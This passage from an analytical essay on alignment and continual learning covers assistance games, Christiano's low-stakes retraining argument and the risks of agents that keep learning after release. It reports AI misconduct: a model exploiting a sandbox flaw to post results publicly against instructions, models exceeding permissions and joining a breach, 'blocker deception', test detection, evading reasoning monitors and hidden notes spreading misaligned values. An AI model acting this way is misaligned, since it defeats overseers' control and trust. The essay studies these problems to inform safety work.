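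Shear thinks alignment is something agents do continually. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a podcast episode from November 2025, he compares it to family life. Families stay together because their members are "constantly re-knitting the fabric", and if they stop, the family goes away. He thinks morality works the same way. People once accepted slavery and later discovered that it was wrong, so a moral agent must be able to learn from experience what it should do. He believes a child who only follows rules will grow up to be dangerous. He also says that nobody has any idea how to build this kind of learning, and he sees this as a reason to work on it.

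Softmax calls the goal organic alignment, which its *Align to flourish* defines as interdependent individuals coming to share the goal of their group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do. The alternative is hierarchical alignment, in which a system obeys a person or a set of rules. This works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter, so obedience is most reliable in weak systems, where it matters least.

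Softmax does its research in simple game-like simulations where many agents learn at once, adapting to one another as they change. It hopes that small groups will learn to align and begin to act as larger agents, which can then learn to align at the next scale up, and eventually with humans. The plan assumes that cooperation learned among simulated agents will extend to people, even though the agents did not depend on people while learning to cooperate.

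That assumption drew objections in the comments on the LessWrong post *alignment first intelligence later*. One critic pointed out that human societies align organically and have still produced Stalin and Mao, and worried that AI systems aligned with one another might come to see people as parasites on the group. A defender granted that the approach could never produce a system that matches a fixed specification, and called this intentional. The defender argued that any specification of goodness is a model of goodness and will fail in conditions far enough from those it was made for.

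Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and appears in the same podcast episode as Shear, partly agrees. He has never believed that someone could write down the right values and fix them for all time. But he takes liberal democracy as his model, where people with different values coexist and argue, and he still wants an AI to follow his instructions. On his view, much of the moral learning could happen in institutions, while AI systems keep following instructions.

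The comparison with cells also supports self-changing models less than it seems to. A liver cell and a muscle cell in the same body carry nearly identical DNA, which changes very little over a lifetime. They stay in their roles largely because of signals from other cells and lasting chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell therefore resembles a frozen model with good inputs and a written memory at least as much as it resembles a model that rewrites its weights.

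### Agents that stay uncertain

Assistance games offer a more precise reason for an agent to accept correction. The agent's task is to give a person what she wants, but it starts out unsure what that is, so her objections are useful information about its goal. Spizzirri credits the framework to a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and treats a later version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the best attempt to build openness into a fixed design.

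Suppose the fitness agent is deciding whether to sign the user up for a marathon. It estimates a 60% chance that she would love it, worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth −10.

- Sign her up without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Ask, and drop the plan if she objects: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is better by 4 points. The agent gains by letting the user stop it, so nobody had to add a rule about obeying her.

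The objection is that this reason weakens as the agent learns. At 99% confidence, signing the user up is worth 9.8 and asking her first is worth 9.9. If she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.4, because she would sometimes veto a plan she would have loved, and the agent does better by signing her up without asking. Safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, it no longer benefits from their corrections.

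If the agent is right about the user, little is lost. The danger is that it is confident and wrong, which can happen when the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. Spizzirri argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one at all. If Berlin was right about conflicting values, the agent may grow more and more certain about a utility function that does not exist.

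One reply is to give the agent a reason to keep learning for as long as it operates. Suppose it allows a 5% chance that the user's wishes have reversed since it last asked. Its confidence falls from 99% to about 94%, and asking is again the better choice, though narrowly, with an expected value of 8.9 against 8.8, even with her occasional errors. But the designer chose the 5%. An agent that could revise it might conclude that her wishes hardly ever change, and its deference would fade again.

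### Who or what has to learn

These arguments make it hard to believe that a developer could align a highly autonomous system at release and then leave it alone. Conditions and people's wishes change, and a target that nobody revises becomes easier to exploit. Someone or something has to keep updating the system, but the arguments don't show that the deployed model has to do this itself.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of judging alignment by scoring a model's outputs on fixed inputs, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. If they are right, developers need to look at how people use a system. They can do that with a frozen model and replace it when they find a fault.

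Alignment can be a continuing process, in something like Shear's sense, while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from different disciplines to keep diaries of moments when a language model's response did not fit the situation. In workshops, the participants then worked out which of their values were at risk and how they would like to respond. They imagined maps and sliders for understanding and adjusting the model, and sometimes preferred not to use it at all. The study explored what users want and did not test whether their proposals work. In nearly all of the proposals, people notice the problems and make the adjustments.

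Silver and Sutton do want the agent itself to adapt, but in another footnote to their essay they allow it to learn either by updating its weights or by adapting to feedback in its context. Their safety argument depends on the lessons lasting, and a written memory might be enough for that. In the fitness example, the user's new sleep weight is a single number that a file could hold.

The argument needs a further premise to show that the deployed model itself must learn, and that premise could be about speed. Spizzirri suggests that, at the frontier of capability, a system's ability to exploit the gap between its fixed target and reality grows faster than retraining can close that gap. This is an empirical claim, and supporting it would require measuring both rates. Even if it is true, developers might respond by automating their cycle of retraining and testing, as Cursor has partly done.

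Another possible reason concerns what it means to have values. Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Spizzirri argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, and that a system trained against a frozen score responds only to the score. He compares a lookup table that returns "2" for "1+1" with a calculator. Both give the right answer, but only the calculator does arithmetic. The comparison fits his conclusion poorly, because a calculator does not learn in use either. It does arithmetic because of how it works inside, and a frozen network could in principle have the internal workings needed to respond to moral reasons.

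He could answer that moral concepts change while arithmetic does not, so a mechanism that was responsive at release would not remain so. This reply returns to his third premise and to whether people could supply the new concepts in a document or through retraining. He holds that nobody could supply a system's values ready-made, because interaction partly constitutes them. He accepts that he has no criteria yet for telling genuine responsiveness from a good simulation in any particular system, which makes his position hard to test.

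Finally, a model that changed its own values would have to improve them at least as reliably as its developers could, and the arguments for change do not show that it would. The claim that alignment needs learning after deployment is most plausible for a system that works for months where its developers cannot monitor it, on problems that raise moral questions nobody considered before release. But those are also the conditions in which it would be hardest to check what the system had learned.

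## The case that retraining by developers is enough

Someone can accept that a released model's values will need correcting but think the model doesn't have to correct them itself, because developers already do. They watch how the model behaves, work out what went wrong, change the training, the tests or the intended values, and release a better model. This is slower than learning inside the model would be, but people can stop it at any step.

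### Learning from each release

OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden leap. If that were right, today's systems would be useful mainly as practice, and the safe course would be to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

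Retraining by developers works only if the next model is similar enough to the current one for the lessons to carry over. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that models may change abruptly from one to the next, so that old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He adds that developers who wait for visible harm from a technology that improves exponentially will respond too late. OpenAI partly agrees, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

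OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one turn of the loop in unusual detail. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. This model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually given up. On one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. So the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it ran in) and posted the results on GitHub. The tests OpenAI had run beforehand had not captured this kind of behaviour.

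OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also looked for causes and found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. Training on that skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions and can pause the run for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention after several weeks.

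People helped most here by tracing the fault. A system that only lowered the probability of whatever preceded a bad outcome might never have identified forgotten instructions as part of the problem. The replay is weaker evidence about the model's values because it mainly measured whether the monitor caught bad actions. A model can keep a bad disposition while a monitor blocks its effects.

In a second case, two OpenAI models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released by then, and the other was unreleased. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. It then paused training of new models for two weeks, increased its monitoring of agents and isolated its testing environments more thoroughly.

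OpenAI also built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI did not build Astra from an earlier model, so any lesson from the incident reached it through the developer.

The 0% probably overstates how well the loop works, since OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. In a broader comparison of 54,000 simulated tasks, OpenAI found that monitors raised about half as many of the more serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is real progress, but far less than the improvement on the fault that had just embarrassed the company.

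### Revising the intended values

Developers can also change the standard they train towards. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and invites the public to comment on future versions. OpenAI says that society should set the broad bounds on what AI may do, and that these should evolve with human values. It has revised the document several times since 2024. In October 2025, it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover users who show signs of delusion or mania. Testers could not have found this gap by comparing the model with the earlier text, because the earlier guidance did not cover these users.

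Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says the document is likely to change in important ways. The company asks Claude models for feedback on it, and writes that it wants to know where Claude disagrees with its approach and could change its decisions as a result.

A frozen model can therefore help revise its successors' values, although it cannot change its own and people decide what to do with its opinion. It is unclear how much weight that opinion deserves. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, so Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the constitution is right. Disagreement is more informative because it appears despite that training, although it could also be a side effect of some other part of the training.

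Retraining weakens Spizzirri's argument against closed specifications, because the developer can rewrite the objective between releases and reword a value whose meaning has shifted. Each version is still only a snapshot, as he says, so what matters is how much harm it can do before the next one replaces it.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, offered a way to answer that question. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

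In such a situation, developers do not have to anticipate every hard case before release, because they can train on the decisions that come up. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but the new conditions soon appear in the data, and retraining adapts the system to them. Each bad decision in the meantime does little harm, so the total harm during the adjustment is also small.

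The formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the harm bound, the largest difference any one decision can make to the overall result if the system behaves well from then on.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before an update that uses the results of a given decision takes effect.

Regret is the total amount by which the system's results fall short of an aligned model's. The goal is to keep regret to no more than O(ρk√T), where the O means that the formula ignores constant factors.

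If every decision went as badly as it could, the loss would be ρT. As a share of that total stake, the permitted shortfall is

ρk√T ÷ ρT = k/√T

With a million decisions, √T is 1,000. A latency of 1,000 then gives a share of 100%, a bound that would hold even if every decision went wrong. A latency of 10 gives 1%. The slower developer can also reach 1%, but only after ten billion decisions, because 100 times the latency requires 10,000 times as many decisions.

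The square root comes from the step size η in the training rule. Take a latency of 1, and let D be the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and G the steepest slope the training meets. A standard result then limits the regret to

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The first term is the loss from getting to good weights, which is high if the steps are small, and the second is the loss from overreacting to each new example, which is high if they are large. If D and G are 1 and T is a million, a step size of 0.001 makes each term 500, for a total of 1,000, or √T. Steps ten times larger or smaller both raise the total to 5,050. This is the stability-plasticity dilemma again, and the best step size depends on how long the system will run.

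The result holds under changing conditions because it makes no assumption about which examples arrive or in what order. But it compares the system with a single set of weights that does well over the whole run. If behaviour that is good one year is bad the next, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases, no such set exists, and doing nearly as well as the best fixed model may be of little use.

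The proof also covers only convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always brings the weights closer to the bottom. Neural networks have losses with many separate valleys, so they aren't convex. Christiano still expects networks to learn about as well as the formula suggests, and wrote that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with this.

However, the formula may overstate the harm from delay. Suppose a developer trained k copies of the system and let them take turns. Each copy would make T/k decisions, seeing the result of each before making the next, so its regret would be about ρ√(T/k). The k copies' combined regret would be about ρ√(kT), or √(k/T) of the total stake. For a latency of k = 1,000 and a million decisions, that is about 3% instead of 100%. Few developers would want to run a product this way, but the calculation shows that a slow loop can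 still have a useful guarantee if the loss is convex.

Real training may do better still. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, notes that existing guarantees for methods that repeatedly retrain on new feedback limit regret to logarithmic growth in T, and that even these can seem pessimistic given how well the methods work. Those guarantees measure regret differently from Christiano's, so the rates are not directly comparable.

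The most important assumption in Christiano's argument is that developers have a good objective. He begins by supposing that they can measure the value of each decision exactly. They can't, and some consequences take years to appear, so he lowers the aim to doing as well as an aligned model would, according to the best available estimates. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of a system that behaves badly before anyone can retrain it, not to show that finding a good objective is easy.

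With retraining, therefore, the model no longer has to behave well in situations it has never met, but its judges have to recognise good behaviour in them. If the judges of the health assistant mistake reassurance for good advice, retraining will teach it to reassure people in new situations too. A system can also be unsafe when each decision has low stakes, and Christiano warns that things could deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, none of which people understand. The low-stakes assumption itself fails if a single error is too large to correct.

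The formula does not depend on who does the retraining. In it, a developer who releases a model every quarter and a model that updates itself every night differ only in k. If the assumptions hold, the argument therefore counts against the claim that alignment requires the deployed model to learn, but it supports the weaker claim that faster learning would help. The guarantee covers only a system that somebody keeps training, so a developer who stops retraining cannot rely on it.

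Latency here is counted in decisions, which makes it easy to underestimate. At 10,000 conversations a day, the health assistant's worst case of 111 days between a fault and its correction is 1.11 million conversations. If its use grows tenfold and the release schedule stays the same, the latency grows to 11.1 million. Running ten times as many copies of an agent would have the same effect. Developers whose models do more work each year therefore have to shorten the cycle to keep k constant.

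### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Testing before release can catch a fault while k is still very small. For example, OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026. It cancelled the release in late September over concerns that its researchers had raised in internal testing, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

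A developer that freezes and tests each version of a model has an obvious point at which to reject a faulty one. If a model updates itself during use, it could develop faults without reaching such a point, unless its developer has built one in.

On November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI thus kept a model it thought was worse from the public, but the models it released next were not clearly better than the one the public already had.

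However, the new models more often failed to report problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This fix changed the software around the model without changing the weights. It is quick and easy to reverse, and anyone can read it. But the tendency is still in the weights, so a programmer who uses the model outside Codex may need to write similar instructions.

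Mowshowitz thinks flat scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading over time. The company's own results offer some support for this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Models that behave well because they recognise a test are a more serious problem for the retraining view than slow releases are. Developers will approve such a model and learn about the fault only once it is in use, if at all. Retraining more often would not help much, because the next version would face the same tests. However, a model that kept learning would be no easier to check.

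### Slow releases and local faults

Safety work can itself lengthen the retraining loop. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-6 Astra came out some weeks late, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face breach and partly because the company took extra time to make the model safe. During such a delay, people keep using the older model, whose faults prompted the work. The developer can limit the damage with monitors and added instructions, or withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

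Companies also disagree about when a pause is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some model work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Business decisions therefore affect how reliably the loop corrects errors, but Christiano's formula does not include them.

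Developers never learn of some faults. Suppose one clinic accounts for 200 of the health assistant's 300,000 conversations a month, and its patients use a local expression for chest pain that the assistant takes for indigestion. Even if the assistant gets all 200 wrong, they are less than 0.07% of the total, so anyone watching the overall error rate is unlikely to notice. The clinic's staff may notice within a week. The delay before the developer corrects this fault is effectively infinite, however often it releases a new model.

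Here, continual learning could differ from retraining in more than speed, because the clinic's copy could learn things that other copies do not and could learn from records that the clinic is not allowed to share. But a line in the clinic's own instructions to the assistant would probably work as well. Continual learning has a larger advantage when the staff notice that something is wrong but cannot put it into words, or when there are too many small corrections to write down. Its drawback is that every clinic would eventually have a different model, and the developer would have tested none of them.

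Long tasks raise a similar difficulty. An agent that works alone for weeks may make thousands of decisions before the next release, and a better model will not undo what it has already done. To address this, OpenAI let the monitor for its long-running model pause the session and alert the user. If the monitor recognises the problem, the user can then correct the agent without changing its weights.

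Rapid retraining is harder to distinguish from continual learning when all the data reaches the developer and everyone gets the same model. If a new version came out every few minutes, few people would care which term applied. But faster cycles leave less time for people to examine each version before release. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a developer must rely on automated tests for most decisions about whether a version is fit to release, including the kind of decision that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

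## The case that learning after deployment makes alignment harder

Developers currently do safety work last, shaping and testing a model's behaviour after building up its abilities. Nothing the model encounters in use can undo that work in its weights. Subramani, Arike and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts. If an agent kept learning, developers would lose this advantage, because the agent's most recent training would come from what it encountered in use.

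The sequence's two main concerns are that an agent's values may change after release and that safeguards designed for a fixed model may stop working. Most of the sequence is reasoned forecasting, since today's agents learn only weakly from use. Its aim is more to steer developers towards safer forms of continual learning than to stop it.

### Three routes to changed values

Before release, developers choose what a model trains on. They can remove a task that turns out to reward lying and add examples of the conduct they want. An agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job involves, and learns to do well at it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the sequence, compares this with how work changes people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and those who sell or negotiate for a living often get better at manipulation.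 Its nearest existing example is an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing, which might please the student but not the teacher.

What a model learns on one task can also change its behaviour on others. Training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality had the harmless but unintended effect of making it talk more about goblins.

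Much of this also applies to Cursor's retraining of Composer, but Cursor tests each version first. Subramani and colleagues suggest keeping a similar step, in which a learning agent could get a little character training each day before it resumes work. This training reinforces the traits its developer wants. They are cautiously optimistic that character training will become harder for later learning to override.

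An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about welfare and treating many of their other values as special cases of it. Such changes can be good, as when people extend their concern to animals, or terrible, as when somebody concludes that mass murder would be right because it ends suffering. Ngo suggests that an AI that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might merge the two into a broader goal of gaining influence over people.

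The health assistant's values could change in a similar way. Suppose it values honesty and kindness, and the two conflict when a frightened user asks about a grim diagnosis. It concludes that both serve the user's wellbeing, and records wellbeing as the value to follow next time. This value is simpler and sounds admirable, but it permits comforting lies that honesty had ruled out.

An agent might reflect like this because its values conflict, or because it faces a situation where nobody has worked out what people want. It might also do so after a philosophical discovery changes what one of its values seems to refer to. Developers may even encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. A learning agent can keep the conclusions it reaches, unlike a frozen model without a memory.

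It is far from certain that agents would revise their highest aims this way. An agent could question its methods without questioning its goals. Ngo also notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food. He expects early general AI to hold on to its existing values more than people do, because large networks are less limited in capacity and data than brains and so have less need for simplicity. Systematisation can happen in ordinary training too, but continual learning also allows it to happen after a model has been tested.

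Learning can also change what a value covers without changing the value itself. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche points out that developers train a model's refusals relative to the concepts it has at the time. If the model's concept of "deception" or "harm" later changes, it may stop refusing requests it used to refuse. Learning in deployment could therefore cause the same shift in concepts that Spizzirri wants learning to repair.

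The remaining risk is that misaligned values spread through memory that many copies of an agent share. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally notices it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people cannot read. The note makes those copies care more about the issue, and some of them write notes of their own. Mallen argues that such values are more likely to spread through memory because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task does not.

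Whether a value spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to in later sessions. In a hypothetical case, 1 session in 1,000 produces a note carrying the value. If each note leads to 1.2 more on average, nearly 1 session in 10 will carry the value after 25 rounds. If the average is 0.8, the value dies out. In either case, a test of 1,000 sessions before release would find about one such note.

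When Mallen wrote *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, he knew of no clear examples and called the risk speculative, though experiments have since shown agents copying one another's cheating. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version objected that selection among written memories is probably milder than reinforcement learning, so if reinforcement learning has not produced power-seeking values, selection among memories is unlikely to. The commenter added that this is less reassuring if a developer worked hard to suppress such values in training and then did nothing about them in deployment.

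The three routes could also reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, reflect on it until it became a general aim, and then pass the aim on.

### Why bounded and legible updates are safer

Subramani and colleagues think all these risks are much worse if updates are unbounded and illegible, meaning that people cannot read and check them. A bounded update cannot take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, so the test results remain partly useful. If the health assistant writes "users here dislike being told to see a doctor" in its notes, a reviewer can see the problem and delete the line, but the reviewer may not know the lesson exists if it is stored as a small change to billions of weights.

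Both properties are matters of degree, and text does not guarantee either. An agent that may rewrite all its own instructions can drift far even if it writes them in plain English. And weight updates can be small, and researchers can sometimes interpret them.

Text updates can do harm. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave a personal assistant 89 files of an invented user's data, including emails, finances and health records. In each of 48 test sequences, the assistant worked through five ordinary tasks and could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or skills in response to feedback. The researchers then switched learning off and gave five more tasks, all of which could be completed safely, to both the assistant and a copy that had never learned. The assistants that had learned completed more of these tasks in all but one comparison, but they also made safety errors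 that the copies that had not learned did not make. In one example, feedback led an assistant to adopt a rule that helped with the task at hand, but it later followed the rule in a different setting and disclosed access information that nobody needed.

The researchers searched for such failures, keeping only safety tasks that the non-learning copy had passed and rewriting each one up to five times to find a version that the learning copy failed. The results therefore show that harmless-looking use can make an agent less safe, but not how often it does. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats how often drift occurs without an attacker as an open question. Das and colleagues also found that the change showed up in the assistants' written reasoning, and that a monitor reading it could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. This supports the case for legibility, although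 the finding concerns the reasoning, not the updates.

Storing lessons as text also has drawbacks. An agent whose lessons are all in files can copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. Mallen adds that an agent could hide messages in innocent-looking text, and that developers who insist on readable memory may fall behind those who don't.

Subramani and colleagues nevertheless think it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, especially if text is good enough for most office work. They are less confident about open models, whose release could put pressure on everyone else. The hardest research may require changes to the weights, as Byrnes argues. In that case, companies might keep such agents for internal use and release tested snapshots. The public would then get frozen models, much as it does now, and most of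 the risk would be inside the companies, where outsiders could not easily see it.

### How safety tests go out of date

In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, evaluators test CodeBot before its release and find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. If CodeBot then learns from its users, each finding can stop being true within six months, even if nobody attacks CodeBot.

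The abilities of a model that keeps learning after deployment may change without anyone planning it. For example, security researchers might discuss software weaknesses with the model for good reasons, and it could get better at exploiting them. A report on its abilities written before this change would describe a weaker system.

CodeBot may also come to refuse less often. Users often push back when refused, and most of them are professionals with a legitimate need. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving in usually works out well, and the feedback doesn't show the exceptions. Of 1,000 users who push back, perhaps 950 are legitimate and 50 are criminals, but all 1,000 are pleased when CodeBot gives in. The people the criminals go on to harm don't rate the conversation, so the feedback gives CodeBot no reason to refuse anyone.

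Finally, CodeBot may learn to recognise tests by their formal wording or systematic probing, and behave more carefully during them. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that frozen models can do this too. But testing a learning model more often could make the problem worse, because the tests become part of what it learns from. Chan warns that models may overfit to tests that developers run repeatedly. A developer can test a copy of the model and discard it, so the live model never learns from the test directly. But if the developer also rejects every update that fails, the surviving updates will increasingly be ones that happen to pass.

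More generally, Chan argues that testing and post-training both assume a single fixed model. Developers do them once, before release, and both cost too much to repeat continually. She asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would be 720,000 new versions a day. In another scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about them.

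She also writes that large-scale post-training "cannot be done repeatedly". That is too strong, because Cursor does this with Composer every few hours. But Composer is one model with one main use, and all its users share each version, so Cursor's example does not show how to test a general assistant that learns separately for each user.

Written memory makes testing harder even if the weights never change. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of scenarios, but an agent that has worked for months has accumulated memories that testers didn't have in advance. Developers could invent the same amount of memory, but it is much harder to give it the right history, in which each note influenced what the agent did and therefore what it wrote next. They could instead test agents at intervals during use, which is expensive, or test them without memories and hope the results still apply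 to agents that have them.

Safeguards other than tests also depend on the model not changing after deployment. Some developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, but an agent that keeps learning could pick it up later. Subramani and colleagues also expect that it will become harder to design methods for containing untrusted models.

### Proposed remedies and how far they have got

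The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, with automatic retesting when the model exceeds the limit. The limit has to apply to the total drift, because 180 nightly updates could move a model 180 times as far as a limit on each update allows. Choosing what to measure is harder. Ngo doubts that distance between weights is a good measure, because a small change in weights could alter which values are means to which others. Measuring average behaviour would miss rare faults, such as the health assistant's trouble with one clinic's expression for chest pain.

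Automatic retesting also needs tests that predict how the model will behave later. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that save lessons from experience, and compared the checks made before accepting an update with results on new tasks. The two agreed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A stricter standard for accepting updates led to fewer visible setbacks but did not make the checks more accurate. It could also leave an agent following an old rule after the world had changed. The experiments tested performance more than values, but values are unlikely to be easier to check.

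A log of updates is easy to keep when the updates are text. Coding agents already store lessons in files that their users can open and edit. For weight updates, a log can list the conversations used in training, but nobody can reliably determine what the model learned from them.

Another proposal is to freeze the parts of a model that hold its safe behaviour and let other parts learn, but in ordinary networks the same weights serve both purposes. Titans shows that a design can pair a frozen main network with a memory that learns, although its largest published experiment used a model with only 760 million weights. The frozen part would not necessarily keep the system safe, because its behaviour still depends on the memory's output.

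Chan takes a model for this from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web. Experience easily changes beliefs at the edge, while those at the centre, such as the rules of logic, are much harder to change. She asks whether fundamental values could sit at the centre of an AI's web, and how to make sure they were the right ones. Spizzirri would probably object that a protected centre is another closed specification. The proposal can preserve good values, but would preserve any mistakes in them equally well.

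Developers might also look inside the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares testing behaviour to a driving test for a car that rebuilds itself afterwards, and suggests checking whether the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew, for example, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check them after every update and might spot damage before the behaviour changed. But current methods map a network that doesn't change, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through millions of updates. Knoche's worry about concepts also applies here, since the refusal mechanism could be intact but never switch on because the model no longer classes a dangerous request as dangerous.

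Chan lists two simpler tools that may still work. One is a classifier that screens a model's outputs during use. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks whether behaviour stays the same when something irrelevant changes, so nobody needs to know the right answer. For example, the health assistant should give the same warning about a symptom whether or not the user seems likely to complain. Chan says researchers have not yet applied either tool to continual learning, and that the two together would probably not be enough.

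Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should test how a system changes as it learns, not just its state at release. They distinguish three levels of continual learning: adapting within a session, keeping lessons in an external store, and changing the system's own parameters, which they take to include both its weights and how its parts connect. The first two levels are already in wide use, so the argument applies to many products whose weights are frozen.

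The proposed method starts in a sandbox, where many copies of a system go through long simulated histories with users who react to the copies' actions. At intervals, evaluators pause learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change, so that people can intervene early. Only parts of this method exist. Researchers have built a predictor for learning within a single session, and SEABench follows agents through short sequences of tasks, but nobody has shown that either approach works over months of use.

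Forecasting from sandbox runs may not work for every system. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubles every session, a difference of 0.001 passes 1 after ten sessions, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten sessions. Other systems have several states they can settle into, and some of these may be very rare. If 1 user history in 10,000 leads to a bad state, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 sandbox runs will reach it. With a million users, about 100 would end up there.

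Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a single run can reveal either problem, but no number of good runs can rule them out. They recommend designing systems that are easier to predict. Developers could limit how much experience a system accumulates, pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable, or use contractive updates, which bring different copies closer together over time. But a predictable system can still settle on the wrong values, as the toy rule for caution did when its feedback was distorted.

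### Rules built around a release date

Much AI regulation is also designed for models that don't change after release. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. Both contain provisions that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of capability. This measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities in use. An audit before release also becomes less reliable, since a model that cannot help with a biological weapon when audited might later learn enough to do so in a pharmaceutical laboratory. And if each user's copy develops separately, regulators will eventually have a different model to regulate for each user.

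Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but had little chance of noticing it, and the developer, who would have known what to look for, no longer controlled the model. Regulating AI companies instead of their models does not fully solve this, because important changes would happen after the companies had done their part.

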